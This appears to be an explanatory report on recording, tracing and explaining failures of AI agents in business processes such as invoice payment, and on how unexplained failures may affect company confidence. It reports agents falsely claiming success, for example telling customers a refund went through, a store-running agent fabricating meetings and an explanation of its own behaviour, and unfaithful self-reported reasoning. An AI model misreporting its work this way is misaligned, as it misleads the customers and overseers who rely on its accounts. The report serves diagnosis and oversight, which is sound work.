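# Observability and explainability of AI agents in core business processes, and how unexplained failures affect organisational confidence

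## Agents in business processes and the claim about unexplained failures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses the steps needed to complete a task and carries them out with software tools. If a customer complains, the agent might look up the order, read the refund policy, issue the refund and write back, without a person approving any of it. Companies now use agents in their core business processes, the work they depend on to operate, such as payments, orders, claims, customer service and running their own software. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) described a trial by the card network Visa and two billing-software companies, BILL and Billtrust, in which agents pay approved invoices from start to finish through suppliers' own payment websites. The agents use digital stand-ins for card details,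 and no human authenticates the payment, according to *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026).

When an agent makes a mistake in a core business process, the people responsible sometimes cannot find out why. The claim at issue is that these unexplained failures harm a company beyond the immediate damage, because leaders lose confidence in agents and then cut back on them. The claim is plausible, but it combines several causal steps, and it is easy to treat evidence for one step as evidence for the whole claim.

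### Agents and fixed workflows

Companies automated invoice processing long before language models existed. A programmer wrote rules for the system to pay an invoice if the supplier, amount and order number matched, and otherwise send it to a clerk. Under these rules, the same invoice always takes the same path, and an engineer can read the code to find out why the system paid it.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, where the model directs its own steps and use of tools. A workflow may contain a language model, for instance to read a scanned invoice, but it becomes an agent when the model also chooses the next step. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then repeatedly calls a tool and reads the result until it treats the task as complete or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

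The loop makes failures harder to investigate because the agent's path is determined only as it runs. If nobody recorded the path, investigators cannot recover it from code, and a second attempt at the same task may go another way. Anthropic also warns of compounding errors. A misreading early in the run becomes an input to everything after it, so the damage may appear many steps after its cause. Several agents working together make the path longer. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for such co-ordinated groups, although everyday usage is looser.

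### An invoice paid twice

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's accounts-payable agent matches incoming invoices to purchase orders and approves payment. It pays a supplier's invoice for €18,400, then pays it again a few days later. Both runs end with the status "completed". The right fix depends on the cause. The supplier may have sent a second copy that the agent took for a new invoice. The first payment may have appeared to time out, so the agent retried it, or a search for earlier payments may have wrongly come back empty.

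People and older software pay invoices twice too. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reported that Trustmi, which sells payment-checking software, analysed $240 billion of company payments over one year. Duplicates made up about half of the $5 billion in errors that Trustmi says it caught, and they persisted in large organisations that already matched invoices to purchase orders and ran duplicate checks. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but they are a reason to check the controls around a model before blaming the model.

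### How a run can finish cleanly and be wrong

An error message normally means that an operation could not run, so a second payment of €18,400 that goes through would not normally trigger one. This problem is older than agents. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind a widely used standard for recording software behaviour, gives the example of a shop website that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks on them.

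Agents can also fail without raising an error by taking valid steps in the wrong order. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who asks to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns a success code.

The fault may also lie in what a tool returns. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a reply that looks successful but does not answer the request. The empty payment search in the invoice example would be such a failure. Warnings alone did little in the paper's tests. Agents still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time after a warning, and this rate fell to 18.2% only when a short prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined".

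An agent's own report of what it did can also be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined "false success", in which an agent wrongly reports that it has completed a task, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows none. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from a public benchmark that checks the final state of the database. False success accounted for 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, or about one in ten of all runs in each domain. In the telecom tasks it accounted for only 3% of failures. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may explain the gap, though Advani wants more settings of this kind tested before calling the link causal. Similarly, *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems, classed about 75% of failures as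 silent, mostly plausible-looking but useless answers. These are benchmark results for particular models and can't be read as failure rates for a live payments department.

### Seeing the steps and knowing the reason

A log is a time-stamped message that software writes as it runs. On its own, it often lacks context, such as which request it belongs to. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or tool call, and a trace puts the spans of one agent run in order, from the request to the final effect. Traces range from output-only logs, which record only each agent's outputs and actions, to full traces, which also include each step's inputs, the tool results, the configuration and the design of the system.

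Observability is how well a team can work out what happened inside a system from the records it produces. Explainability is how well the team can say why the agent acted as it did, in terms that a given audience can use and check. An engineer may be content with "the duplicate search returned an empty list", but an auditor wants to know which control should have stopped the payment and whether it failed for other invoices. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAGEN* that the two terms come from different fields. Software engineers use "observability" for monitoring and debugging, while "explainability" grew out of research on making a model's predictions intelligible to people.

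A team can have a lot of observability and little explainability. In the reimbursement example that Wang, Pei and colleagues give, an agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every span in the trace completes successfully, but the agent has misclassified a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity. The trace shows where the error happened but doesn't explain why the agent made it.

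In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where staff could read its messages and notes. On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. Its notes later recorded a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security team explained that someone had modified the agent as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic, which had built the model, wrote that "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion".

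The notes in that case contained a false explanation. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, not just plausible ones. If the manufacturer's staff ask the accounts-payable agent why it paid twice, it will probably give a sensible answer, and they will need another way to check whether that answer is faithful.

An opaque failure is one whose cause the responsible team cannot establish from the evidence it has. Opacity therefore depends on the team and its records as well as on the agent. A finance department that has only a log of the agent's outputs may be unable to explain the double payment, while engineers with a full trace may explain it easily. Opaque failures are different from silent failures, which nobody has noticed yet. The cause of a silent failure may be plain within minutes of someone noticing it, while a crash that is noticed immediately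 can remain unexplained permanently.

### Three times on one timeline

Reports of failures often give a single duration, which can mean the time until someone noticed the failure, reversed its effects or found its cause. Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice by mistake, making the second payment on 3 March. On 24 March the supplier's bookkeeper mentions the overpayment. By 27 March the money is back and a clerk is approving payments by hand. On 9 April an engineer establishes that the agent's search for earlier payments had failed.

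Detection time, from the failure to someone noticing it, is 21 days. Recovery time, from noticing the failure to restoring correct service, is 3 days. Diagnosis time, from noticing the failure to establishing its cause, is 16 days. The company therefore restored correct service 13 days before it established the cause.

That order of events is common enough in practice. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They distinguish detection, triage (finding the team responsible), diagnosis and mitigation, and note that engineers working to tight deadlines favour quick measures such as rolling back to an earlier version. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents they examined in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Generative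 AI incidents also took longer to mitigate than those in other services, 1.12 against 0.65 on a scale that does not show actual durations. This comparison measures the time taken to mitigate incidents rather than diagnose them, and the services host models rather than run agents.

Noticing a failure can take longer than every other stage of dealing with it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent system that Wu owns and operates. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person discovered the failure by reading the system's output while the automated checks showed nothing wrong. Someone who hears that such a failure "took two months" could easily blame poor records, when the delay arose because nobody was looking for the failure.

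Recovery also has limits. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran 32 simulated tasks, such as updating an order, three times each, and some of the actions had permanent effects. Repair after the run raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50% because the repair could not undo what the agent had already done.

### The claim as a chain

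The claim is that when an agent fails and the record of the run is inadequate, diagnosis is slow or inconclusive, so leaders lose confidence and the company cuts funding, halts expansion or takes away some of the agent's autonomy. Organisational confidence here means leaders' willingness to fund agents, extend them to more work and let them act without approval.

| Link | What would support it | What would undermine it |
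|---|---|---|
| Failed runs leave inadequate records | Teams go back to their failures and find inputs or tool results missing | Most failed runs left a full trace |
| Inadequate records slow or defeat diagnosis | Given fuller records of the same failures, investigators find the cause sooner or more often | Fuller records make no difference |
| Failed diagnosis lowers confidence | Leaders lose more confidence after an unexplained failure than after an explained one of equal cost | Confidence follows the size of the damage, explained or not |
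| Lower confidence leads to cuts | Budgets, roll-outs or permissions shrink after confidence falls | Companies expand anyway, or cut for other reasons |

The link from records to diagnosis is the easiest to test, because a researcher can plant a fault, hold everything else constant and vary what the investigator sees. However, planted faults may be simpler than real ones. Collections of real incidents avoid this problem, but their selection rules can exclude the failures that nobody managed to explain. Chen and colleagues admitted an incident to their in-depth sample only if it came with a detailed root-cause analysis, and Wu counted only incidents with a finished post-mortem. These rules make sense for a study of causes, but they mean that neither collection can show how common opaque failures are. Wu adds that failures still silent today are missing too. A close study of one system can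 capture details that broad surveys of test runs cannot, such as how many weeks a failure stayed silent and who finally noticed it, but its findings may not hold for other systems.

Interviews and surveys cover more companies but show less about causes. Wang, Koh and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners at one multinational, which is enough to learn what frustrates people about agent logs but far too few to estimate how common those frustrations are elsewhere. A large survey can estimate that. But if companies with better records also report faster diagnosis, the reason may be that they have better engineers. The survey's sponsor may also sell the monitoring tools that the answers favour.

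Testing whether unexplained failures reduce confidence requires comparing them with explained failures of similar cost. A finance director who has just lost track of €18,400 may well lose confidence in the agent even if an engineer explains everything the next morning. The explanation could make matters worse if it shows that the agent cannot tell a copy from a new invoice. Experiments can vary the explanation while keeping the damage constant, though their participants rarely control a budget. Case reports involve real budgets, and one clear case of a company expanding its use of agents after an unexplained failure would show that such failures do not always prevent expansion. No single case can show how often they do. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, expects a serious incident in which agents try to repair a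 system, make it worse and leave humans to sort out the result. Hochstein has "no idea" how people will then respond to the agents' role.

Testing the last link requires evidence of what companies did, since executives who say in a survey that they have lost confidence may still approve next year's budget. The three outcomes can also occur separately. The manufacturer might require a clerk's approval for every payment above €5,000 and double its spending on agents in the same quarter. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because a company that never had much confidence in agents is unlikely to have paid for good records of what they do.

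## What a record of an agent's run contains

Whether a team can diagnose a failed run depends first on what its software recorded while the agent was working. The rows a tool returned, or the exact text the model received, may exist only until the run ends.

### Spans and the links between them

The engineers who build an agent, or the makers of its framework, wrap each operation in recording code, called instrumentation. When the agent calls a tool, the instrumentation records the start and end times, copies selected details into a span and sends the span to a central store.

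Suppose the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent correctly paid the €18,400 invoice on 26 February and then paid it again on 3 March. A full trace of the second run might contain these spans:

| Span | Parent | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Agent run | none | Agent name and version, invoice number |
| B. Model call | A | Instructions and invoice text; the model's request to list the supplier's payments |
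| C. Tool call: list payments | A | Supplier number sent, rows returned |
| D. Model call | A | Everything in B plus the rows; the model's reply, "no earlier payment found", and its request to pay |
| E. Tool call: pay invoice | A | Amount, bank account, payment reference |
| F. Work inside the payment system | E | Checks carried out, ledger entry |

Each span records its own identifier, that of the whole trace and that of its parent, the operation that started it. Monitoring software uses these to rebuild the run as a tree. However, parent links don't show which information influenced which step. Spans B, C and D all have the same parent, and only the input text in span D shows that the model had the payment rows when it wrote "no earlier payment found". Without that text, an investigator knows the order of events but has to guess how one led to another.

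Systems also have to pass the identifiers to one another. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this when a company's application starts an agent. According to its documentation, the toolkit passes the current trace and span identifiers to the agent's process, so the run becomes a branch of the application's own trace. The agent's process forwards the identifiers to every shell command it runs. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second agent's model and tool calls appear beneath the tool call that started it.

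This only works if every system along the way reads the identifiers and attaches them to its own spans. If the payment system ignores them, span F ends up in a separate trace, and someone has to match the two traces by time and amount. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods cover activity inside an agent well but capture interactions between agents and other components less consistently. They argue that detailed records from both ends of a handover are not enough unless something also preserves the relationship between them.

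The double payment involves two runs, so its record is split across two traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes an identifier for grouping messages from the same conversation, but two runs five days apart are unlikely to share one. Engineers would need to put the invoice number on both traces so that a search for it finds both.

### What the fields record

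A useful trace records the exact model used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has one field for the model the company requested and another for the model that generated the response. These can differ, for example when a company requests a model by a general name and the supplier reassigns that name to a newer version. Another field records the version of the agent, which matters because the company may have changed its prompts or tools while the model stayed the same.

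The record should show the instructions and messages as the model received them. Wang, Pei and colleagues point out that many agent frameworks keep only a sliding window of recent text, which may drop early but important instructions. An investigator who has the original instruction file but not the messages sent to the model could easily conclude that the model failed to follow a rule it never received.

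For each retrieved document, OpenTelemetry calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score. These are enough to recover what the agent read only if the document stays the same. If someone edits the payment policy on 10 March, an identifier recorded on 3 March leads to the edited text, so the company also needs the document's version or a copy.

Tool spans have fields for the tool's name, the arguments the agent supplied and the result. An error field is set only when the operation ends in an error. A payment search that omits rows without raising an error would therefore look successful unless the trace also includes the result.

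Permission and approval records show who allowed an action. Anthropic's toolkit can export an event showing whether each tool call was allowed or denied, and a span for the time the agent spent waiting for permission. By default, these events carry the identity of the application's credential, so a company that serves many people through one agent has to add each person's identity itself. In Anthropic's interface for agents that it hosts, a person's response to an approval request is an "allow" or "deny" event that includes the tool call's identifier, which ties the response to a particular payment. The event doesn't show whether the approver read the invoice, although an approval two seconds after the request would be a reason to ask.

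Wang, Sun and colleagues compare logging methods and find that these methods commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but less often record permissions and the agent's stated reasoning. They attribute this to how easily software can observe each item. An input already passes through the instrumentation, but a permission has to be deliberately attached to the action it governs.

OpenTelemetry's fields for a tool call record the result the tool returned, such as "payment accepted", but not the business effect. The bank statement and the ledger show whether €18,400 left the account. If the trace includes the payment reference, an auditor can match it to those records.

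### The OpenTelemetry conventions at the end of 2026

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set agreed names and meanings for these fields, so that different monitoring products can read the same trace. They also add spans for invoking an agent. Traditional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for agents, as noted by Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data.

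OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not yet stable. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's core conventions moved the generative AI definitions into a separate repository, with the status "Development". A notice on the old page, *Moved*, confirms that OpenTelemetry no longer maintains that copy. OpenTelemetry has also told the makers of existing instrumentation not to change which version of the conventions it uses by default, so one company's agents may follow different versions.

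Fngi (2026) warns in *Day 29｜展望*, a Chinese-language post on monitoring agents, that a dashboard may miss some of the data without reporting an error if a software update renames a field the dashboard uses as a filter. Fngi recommends treating field names as versioned contracts and regularly checking how much of the data a dashboard covers. Even when the names match, two systems can use the same field for slightly different things.

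Instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not capture message content by default. Instructions, model inputs and outputs, tool arguments and tool results are all "opt-in", and OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* also describes full content as available "when opted in". The reasons are size, storage cost, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and personal data. A company that wants the content can record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, though it had not yet documented a common way to write those references.

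With the default settings, the manufacturer's trace of the 3 March run would contain model names, tool names, durations and token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). It would show that the payment search ran without an error, but it would not include the rows or the sentence "no earlier payment found". In that respect it holds less than an output-only log. A company can trace its agents and still have almost no evidence about why one of them failed, so a survey answer confirming that a company has tracing does not show that it can explain failures.

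Defaults also vary between products from the same supplier. Anthropic's Agent SDK exports no telemetry until a developer switches it on, and even then leaves out content unless the developer asks for it. By contrast, Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, Word and other Office programs send prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses once a company sets up its own collector (the service that receives the spans).

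OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add instrumentation by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. These could well include calls to custom tools, such as a payment search written by the manufacturer's staff. Covering a whole framework takes more work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), each new framework takes substantial engineering time because someone has to find where to attach the code, map the operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

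### The double payment at three levels of record

Suppose the manufacturer has only an outcome log. It shows two payments with the same supplier, invoice number and amount, both marked "completed". The log cannot show whether the cause of the duplicate was a second copy from the supplier, a retry or a faulty search. A sensible team would make the payment system block repeated invoice numbers, or ask a clerk to approve payments for a while.

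An output-only log also includes the agent's statement, "no earlier payment found". The agent had paid the invoice five days before, so the statement looks made up. The team would probably tighten the agent's instructions, try another model or add a second model to check the first one's conclusions.

The full trace contains the payment search tool's reply, which had 50 rows, oldest first, and a note that there were 63 in total. The payment of 26 February was among the 13 missing rows. The agent's statement was therefore true of the rows it had received. The obvious fix is for the tool to search by invoice number or keep fetching rows until it has them all.

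| Record | What investigators see | Apparent cause | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome log | Two completed payments | Unknown | Block repeated invoices or require approval |
| Output-only log | "No earlier payment found" | The model invented a fact | Change the instructions or the model |
| Full trace | 50 of 63 rows returned, earlier payment missing | The search result was incomplete | Change the payment search |

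The output-only log is in some ways worse than the outcome log here, because it points clearly to the wrong cause. An instruction to "always check for earlier payments" would achieve nothing, since the agent did check. A second model reading the same 50 rows would find no earlier payment either, although it might notice the total. If the team then tested its new instructions on suppliers with fewer than 50 payments, every test would pass. The full trace also shows that any supplier with more than 50 payments on file could have the same problem.

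However, a block on repeated invoices would have prevented this double payment whatever the cause. A company can sometimes protect itself from a known kind of damage without a diagnosis. The search would still be incomplete, though, and the agent might use it for other work, such as telling a supplier which invoices are outstanding.

Even the full trace leaves some things unexplained, such as why the model didn't ask for the other 13 rows when the reply included the total. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a known weakness in which models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. That might explain the failure, but the trace shows only that the total was in the input, not what effect it had. The trace may also include any reasoning the model wrote out, but that reasoning might not be a faithful explanation. Some tools reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote down.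 Wang, Sun and colleagues discuss one of these, Watson, and point out that it infers this reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs.

The trace also doesn't contain the reasons for the human decisions behind the failure, such as setting the limit of 50 rows and allowing the payment system to accept the same invoice number twice. Those reasons are in the code's history and in people's memories.

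### Replay and reruns

Replay lets investigators test an explanation. It starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state at one point in the run, including its messages so far, memory, settings and any unfinished tool calls. With a checkpoint from just before span D, an engineer can replay the agent's decision to pay without rerunning the earlier steps.

One way to continue from there is a recorded replay, in which the software feeds back the saved model replies and tool results so that the run repeats exactly. This is useful for stepping through the run or testing a change to the surrounding code, but it can't show how the model would have behaved with different information.

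In a live replay, the engineer sends the saved input to the model again and can alter one part of it. If the model called the payment tool in all 20 attempts with the original 50 rows, but in none of 20 attempts with all 63, that would be strong evidence that the missing rows mattered. The engineer could then restore the original 50 rows and make the note about the total more prominent, to see whether the model generates a request for the rest. The engineer has to replace the payment tool with a harmless stand-in throughout, because a working one could pay the supplier a third time.

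Running the whole task again is weaker, because the failure may not recur. Models usually pick each token at random from a set of weighted options, so the same input can produce different replies. Some suppliers let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The supplier may also have changed the model, and the company's data will have changed. By the time an engineer looks into the double payment in April, the ledger contains a refund and several newer payments, so the search returns something else.

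Rare failures are especially hard to reproduce by rerunning an agent. If a fault appears independently with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fault that affects 2% of runs, 50 reruns give a 64% chance of seeing it, and 149 give a 95% chance. One clean rerun is therefore very weak evidence that the problem has gone away. A live replay of a single step is easier to repeat, but it is possible only if the company saved the state at the time.

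### Storage, sampling and lost spans

Full traces of agent runs are large partly because each model call normally includes the history of the run so far. If an agent makes 40 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final history is 40,000 tokens long, but a trace that records the complete input for every call holds 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 820,000 tokens. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids most of this repetition.

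A trace can also be too large to use easily. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes telemetry from AI coding agents as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and that people can't make sense of.

Many companies reduce the volume by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. If the manufacturer chose 5% of runs at random as they started, it would have a 5% chance of keeping the trace from 3 March and a 0.25% chance of keeping both payment runs. Choosing after each run ends allows better rules, but the usual ones keep runs that were slow or raised an error, and the second payment run was not slow and raised no error. A company worried about this kind of failure would do better to keep every run that moves money. OpenTelemetry also lets companies upload message content separately,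 whether or not sampling keeps the span.

Spans can also be lost by accident. By default, Anthropic's toolkit sends traces in batches every five seconds, and any data not yet sent is lost if the process is killed. If the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the toolkit drops the data without notifying the application, unless the developer has turned on diagnostic messages. A missing span therefore doesn't prove that the step never happened, and the worst crashes may leave the least complete records.

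### Personal data and tampering

Prompts and tool results contain whatever the agent was working on. For an accounts-payable agent, that includes bank details, the names of contacts and perhaps a sole trader's home address. If the company copies this into its monitoring system, engineers can read records that they aren't allowed to open in the finance system. OpenTelemetry warns that these fields are likely to hold personal data. Storing the content separately lets the company set stricter access rules for it.

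Masking protects sensitive values, but it can also remove evidence. If the software replaces every invoice number with "[hidden]", nobody can tell that two runs handled the same invoice. Using a consistent code for each number lets readers match the runs without seeing the number.

Deleting traces early causes a similar problem. The manufacturer learned of the second payment 21 days after making it. A 14-day limit on keeping message content would have deleted the payment rows a week before anyone knew to look for them. Apart from any legal minimum, a sensible retention period therefore depends on how long failures usually take to be discovered.

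An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the record. A common protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the recalculated hashes for that entry and every later one no longer match those on record. Someone who controls the whole record could replace all the hashes, so the company should regularly save a copy of the latest one where that person can't access it. Even then, matching hashes prove only that the entries haven't changed since they were written. The instrumentation may have left something out or recorded it wrongly.

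If an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit can run commands, the programs it launches can add their own spans to the trace. This helps readers follow the work, but some entries may then come from code that the agent wrote. One answer is to keep a second record outside the agent's reach. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe AgentSight, which monitors an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the operating system from outside the application. They add that records made from outside usually carry less information about what the agent was doing, and that few methods combine them with records made inside the application.

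### Steps inside a supplier's system

A company can instrument its own code, but many agents run partly or entirely on a supplier's servers, where the customer sees only what the supplier chooses to provide. Suppliers have begun to offer more. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta in October that lets customers send traces of agents hosted by Anthropic to their own monitoring tools. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, also has a beta export. Its *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a single file that covers the messages, model calls and actions in an agent's session.

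In its announcement, Anthropic advises customers to review an agent's traces and "then widen its access as it proves reliable". This advice is close to the claim that good records support confidence, but Anthropic sells agents, and the announcement does not include data on how many customers decide this way.

The supplier still controls what these exports contain. A customer can't add a span inside the supplier's software, and usually can't check whether an export is complete. The provider named on a span may not even be the one running the model, according to OpenTelemetry, because some services pass requests to others through the same interface.

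The same limit applies when an agent works on another company's website, as in the Visa pilot. The paying company can record the pages its agent received and the buttons it pressed. But if a supplier's payment portal accepts a payment and then enters it twice, the explanation is in the portal operator's records. The paying company needs to secure the right to see those records before a failure happens, because afterwards the operator may have deleted them or have reasons not to share them.

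## What operating teams need to see and must be able to explain

When an agent fails, the engineer who has to fix it, the manager whose process it disrupted and the customer it affected may all need an explanation. They need different information from the record of the run, and some of them are legally entitled to an answer. Researchers have mostly interviewed the people who build agents.

### Who took part in the interviews

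In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had built multi-agent systems: a startup founder, two product developers and five PhD students, recruited through social media and word of mouth. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and covered the person's most recent system, its failures and how they had looked for the causes.

Wang, Koh and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners at one multinational: seven developers, two research scientists, an engineering manager and two domain experts with limited knowledge of AI. Each talked through an example from their own work. Both teams were gathering ideas for a diagnostic tool, so they asked what people found difficult and what they wanted, and did not measure how often diagnosis succeeds.

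Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the engineers behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also ran an online survey that received 306 valid responses, and drew their main results from the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on only about 30 answers.

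### How developers work through a failed run

Developers usually start with an overview of the run. One developer Sheng and colleagues interviewed had built a system to gather current news about a stock, fetch its past prices and then combine the two. The developer checked the order of the steps first, because the details only made sense if the order was right. All eight interviewees found this stage mentally demanding. They had to read large amounts of agent output, and some took notes or reconstructed the agents' plan by hand.

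Developers then try to find the step that caused the failure. A step that went wrong may not be the cause, because a later step may have made up for it. One interviewee therefore wanted to examine all the steps with the same purpose together, and gave the example of agents analysing CT reports. Such steps can be far apart in a log, and developers had to match them up themselves.

Developers who have found the faulty step still need the surrounding context to decide what to change. Interviewees distinguished sensible steps that ran into an error from steps the agent should never have attempted because they could not help with the task. A pointless step suggests a problem with the agent's planning, while an error in a sensible step may only require fixing a tool.

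In the double payment described earlier, an overview would show that the agent searched for earlier payments before paying, which is the right order. To locate the failure, an engineer has to notice that the search returned only 50 of 63 rows. The engineer then has to interpret the failure by deciding whether the tool should have returned all the rows or the model should have requested the rest.

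The interviews suggest that records can contain too little information, or so much that the relevant parts are hard to find. One participant in the study by Wang, Koh and colleagues described adding print statements to the code to see what was happening, then adding more when something was still missing. The developers in Sheng and colleagues' study more often had plenty of text but struggled to find what was relevant. Recording more would help with missing information, but it could make an unmanageable log worse. A survey that asks only whether a company keeps full traces would miss the difficulty of searching them.

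Some difficulties had little to do with the quality of the records. One participant at the multinational complained that agents' outputs varied so much between runs that a result was "impossible to reproduce". Another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix because the whole sequence of agents had to finish first. Neither research team timed its interviewees' investigations, so these accounts can't show how much time better records would save.

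### What developers ask for

Sheng and colleagues concluded that developers need summaries at several levels of detail. Their tool, DiLLS, has three, adapted from a psychological theory of human activity. For the invoice agent, the top level would be the whole task of paying the invoice, the middle would include the step "check for earlier payments", and the bottom would hold the search and the 50 rows it returned. An engineer could skim the upper levels and open the details only where something looked wrong.

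The summary may leave out the fact an engineer needs. If the middle level said "checked for earlier payments: completed", the engineer might never open the search result. DiLLS uses a language model to write its summaries, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge may contain errors.

Developers also want to compare what the agents planned with what they did. Some interviewees made this comparison by hand because their logs did not record it. DiLLS prompts the system to report its plan, its progress and its reasons for changing the plan, although these reports may not be true. The approach suits systems in which one agent co-ordinates the others. Sheng and colleagues expect it to be harder to use where agents plan as they go, because no single agent's output contains the plan.

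At the multinational, participants wanted clean logs that show each agent's name, task, inputs and outputs. They also wanted to know which agent was responsible for a failure. One described a system of five agents in which perhaps only two had changed anything and the rest were "just checking around". However, the fault may lie outside the agents. Another participant's team ran its own code between agents and had trouble telling whether the agent or the code was wrong.

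Participants also asked for checks on intermediate outputs. One had watched agents carry on to the end of a task "even though nothing went right". A check can be as simple as comparing the number of rows a search returned with the total it reported. Other checks need someone who knows the business. One participant's company had no automated way to judge its agents' work, so it relied on specialists in search-engine marketing to do so by hand. Participants also asked for breakpoints, which pause a run so that a developer can inspect the work so far.

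Of these requests, a check on intermediate outputs would have helped most with the double payment. Comparing the agent's actions with its plan would have revealed nothing, because the two matched. There was only one agent, so attributing the error to an agent would not have helped either. A check that stopped the run when 13 rows were missing would have prevented the second payment, if someone had thought to write it.

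### Priorities in production

Engineers with agents in production did not rank explainability high among their problems. Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank five kinds of challenge. Of the 29 who answered, 38% ranked core technical performance (reliability, scalability and speed) first. Only one person (3%) chose transparency and governance, which included explainability.

This result is some evidence against the idea that unexplained failures are a major obstacle to using agents, but the categories make it hard to interpret. Version tracking for audit was placed under "data and model integrity", and user trust under "compliance and user trust". An engineer who could not find out why an agent kept failing might reasonably have chosen reliability. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, one answer in 29 would be compatible with a true share of up to about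 18%.

Another possible reason is that most of these systems had people checking their work. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated software incidents only recommended a repair, leaving engineers to carry it out. An engineer can reject a bad recommendation without knowing why the agent made it. If a company removes that check, an explanation matters more when something goes wrong, though Pan and colleagues did not test this.

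Human checks also have gaps. One team whose agents worked on insurance approvals got some of its feedback only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. By then, an investigator would have to rely on whatever the system had recorded when the agent acted.

Two other findings affect how easily these teams could keep good records. Seventeen of the 20 had written their own agent software, so ready-made instrumentation for popular frameworks would not cover it. Fewer than 30 survey respondents described their data, and 69% of them said their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information, which full traces would then contain. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates because the field was changing quickly while they collected the data.

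### Missing business users

Hardly any of the interviewees were business users. Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers and technical leads, and Sheng and colleagues interviewed developers and students. Only the two domain experts at the multinational are identified as specialists in something other than software or AI. The startup founder is the closest to an executive with a budget in any of the samples, and no sample lists an auditor or a customer.

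Developers can describe problems they have seen business users face, but they may not know which matter most. Engineers told Pan and colleagues about an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The clinicians might care much less about the agent's steps than about whether a patient's request has reached the insurer. A payments clerk may not want a better trace viewer if the ledger already shows what needs correcting.

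According to Wang, Koh and colleagues, domain experts as well as developers complained that they could not interrupt a run. But two domain experts are too few to tell whether business users generally share the developers' other complaints.

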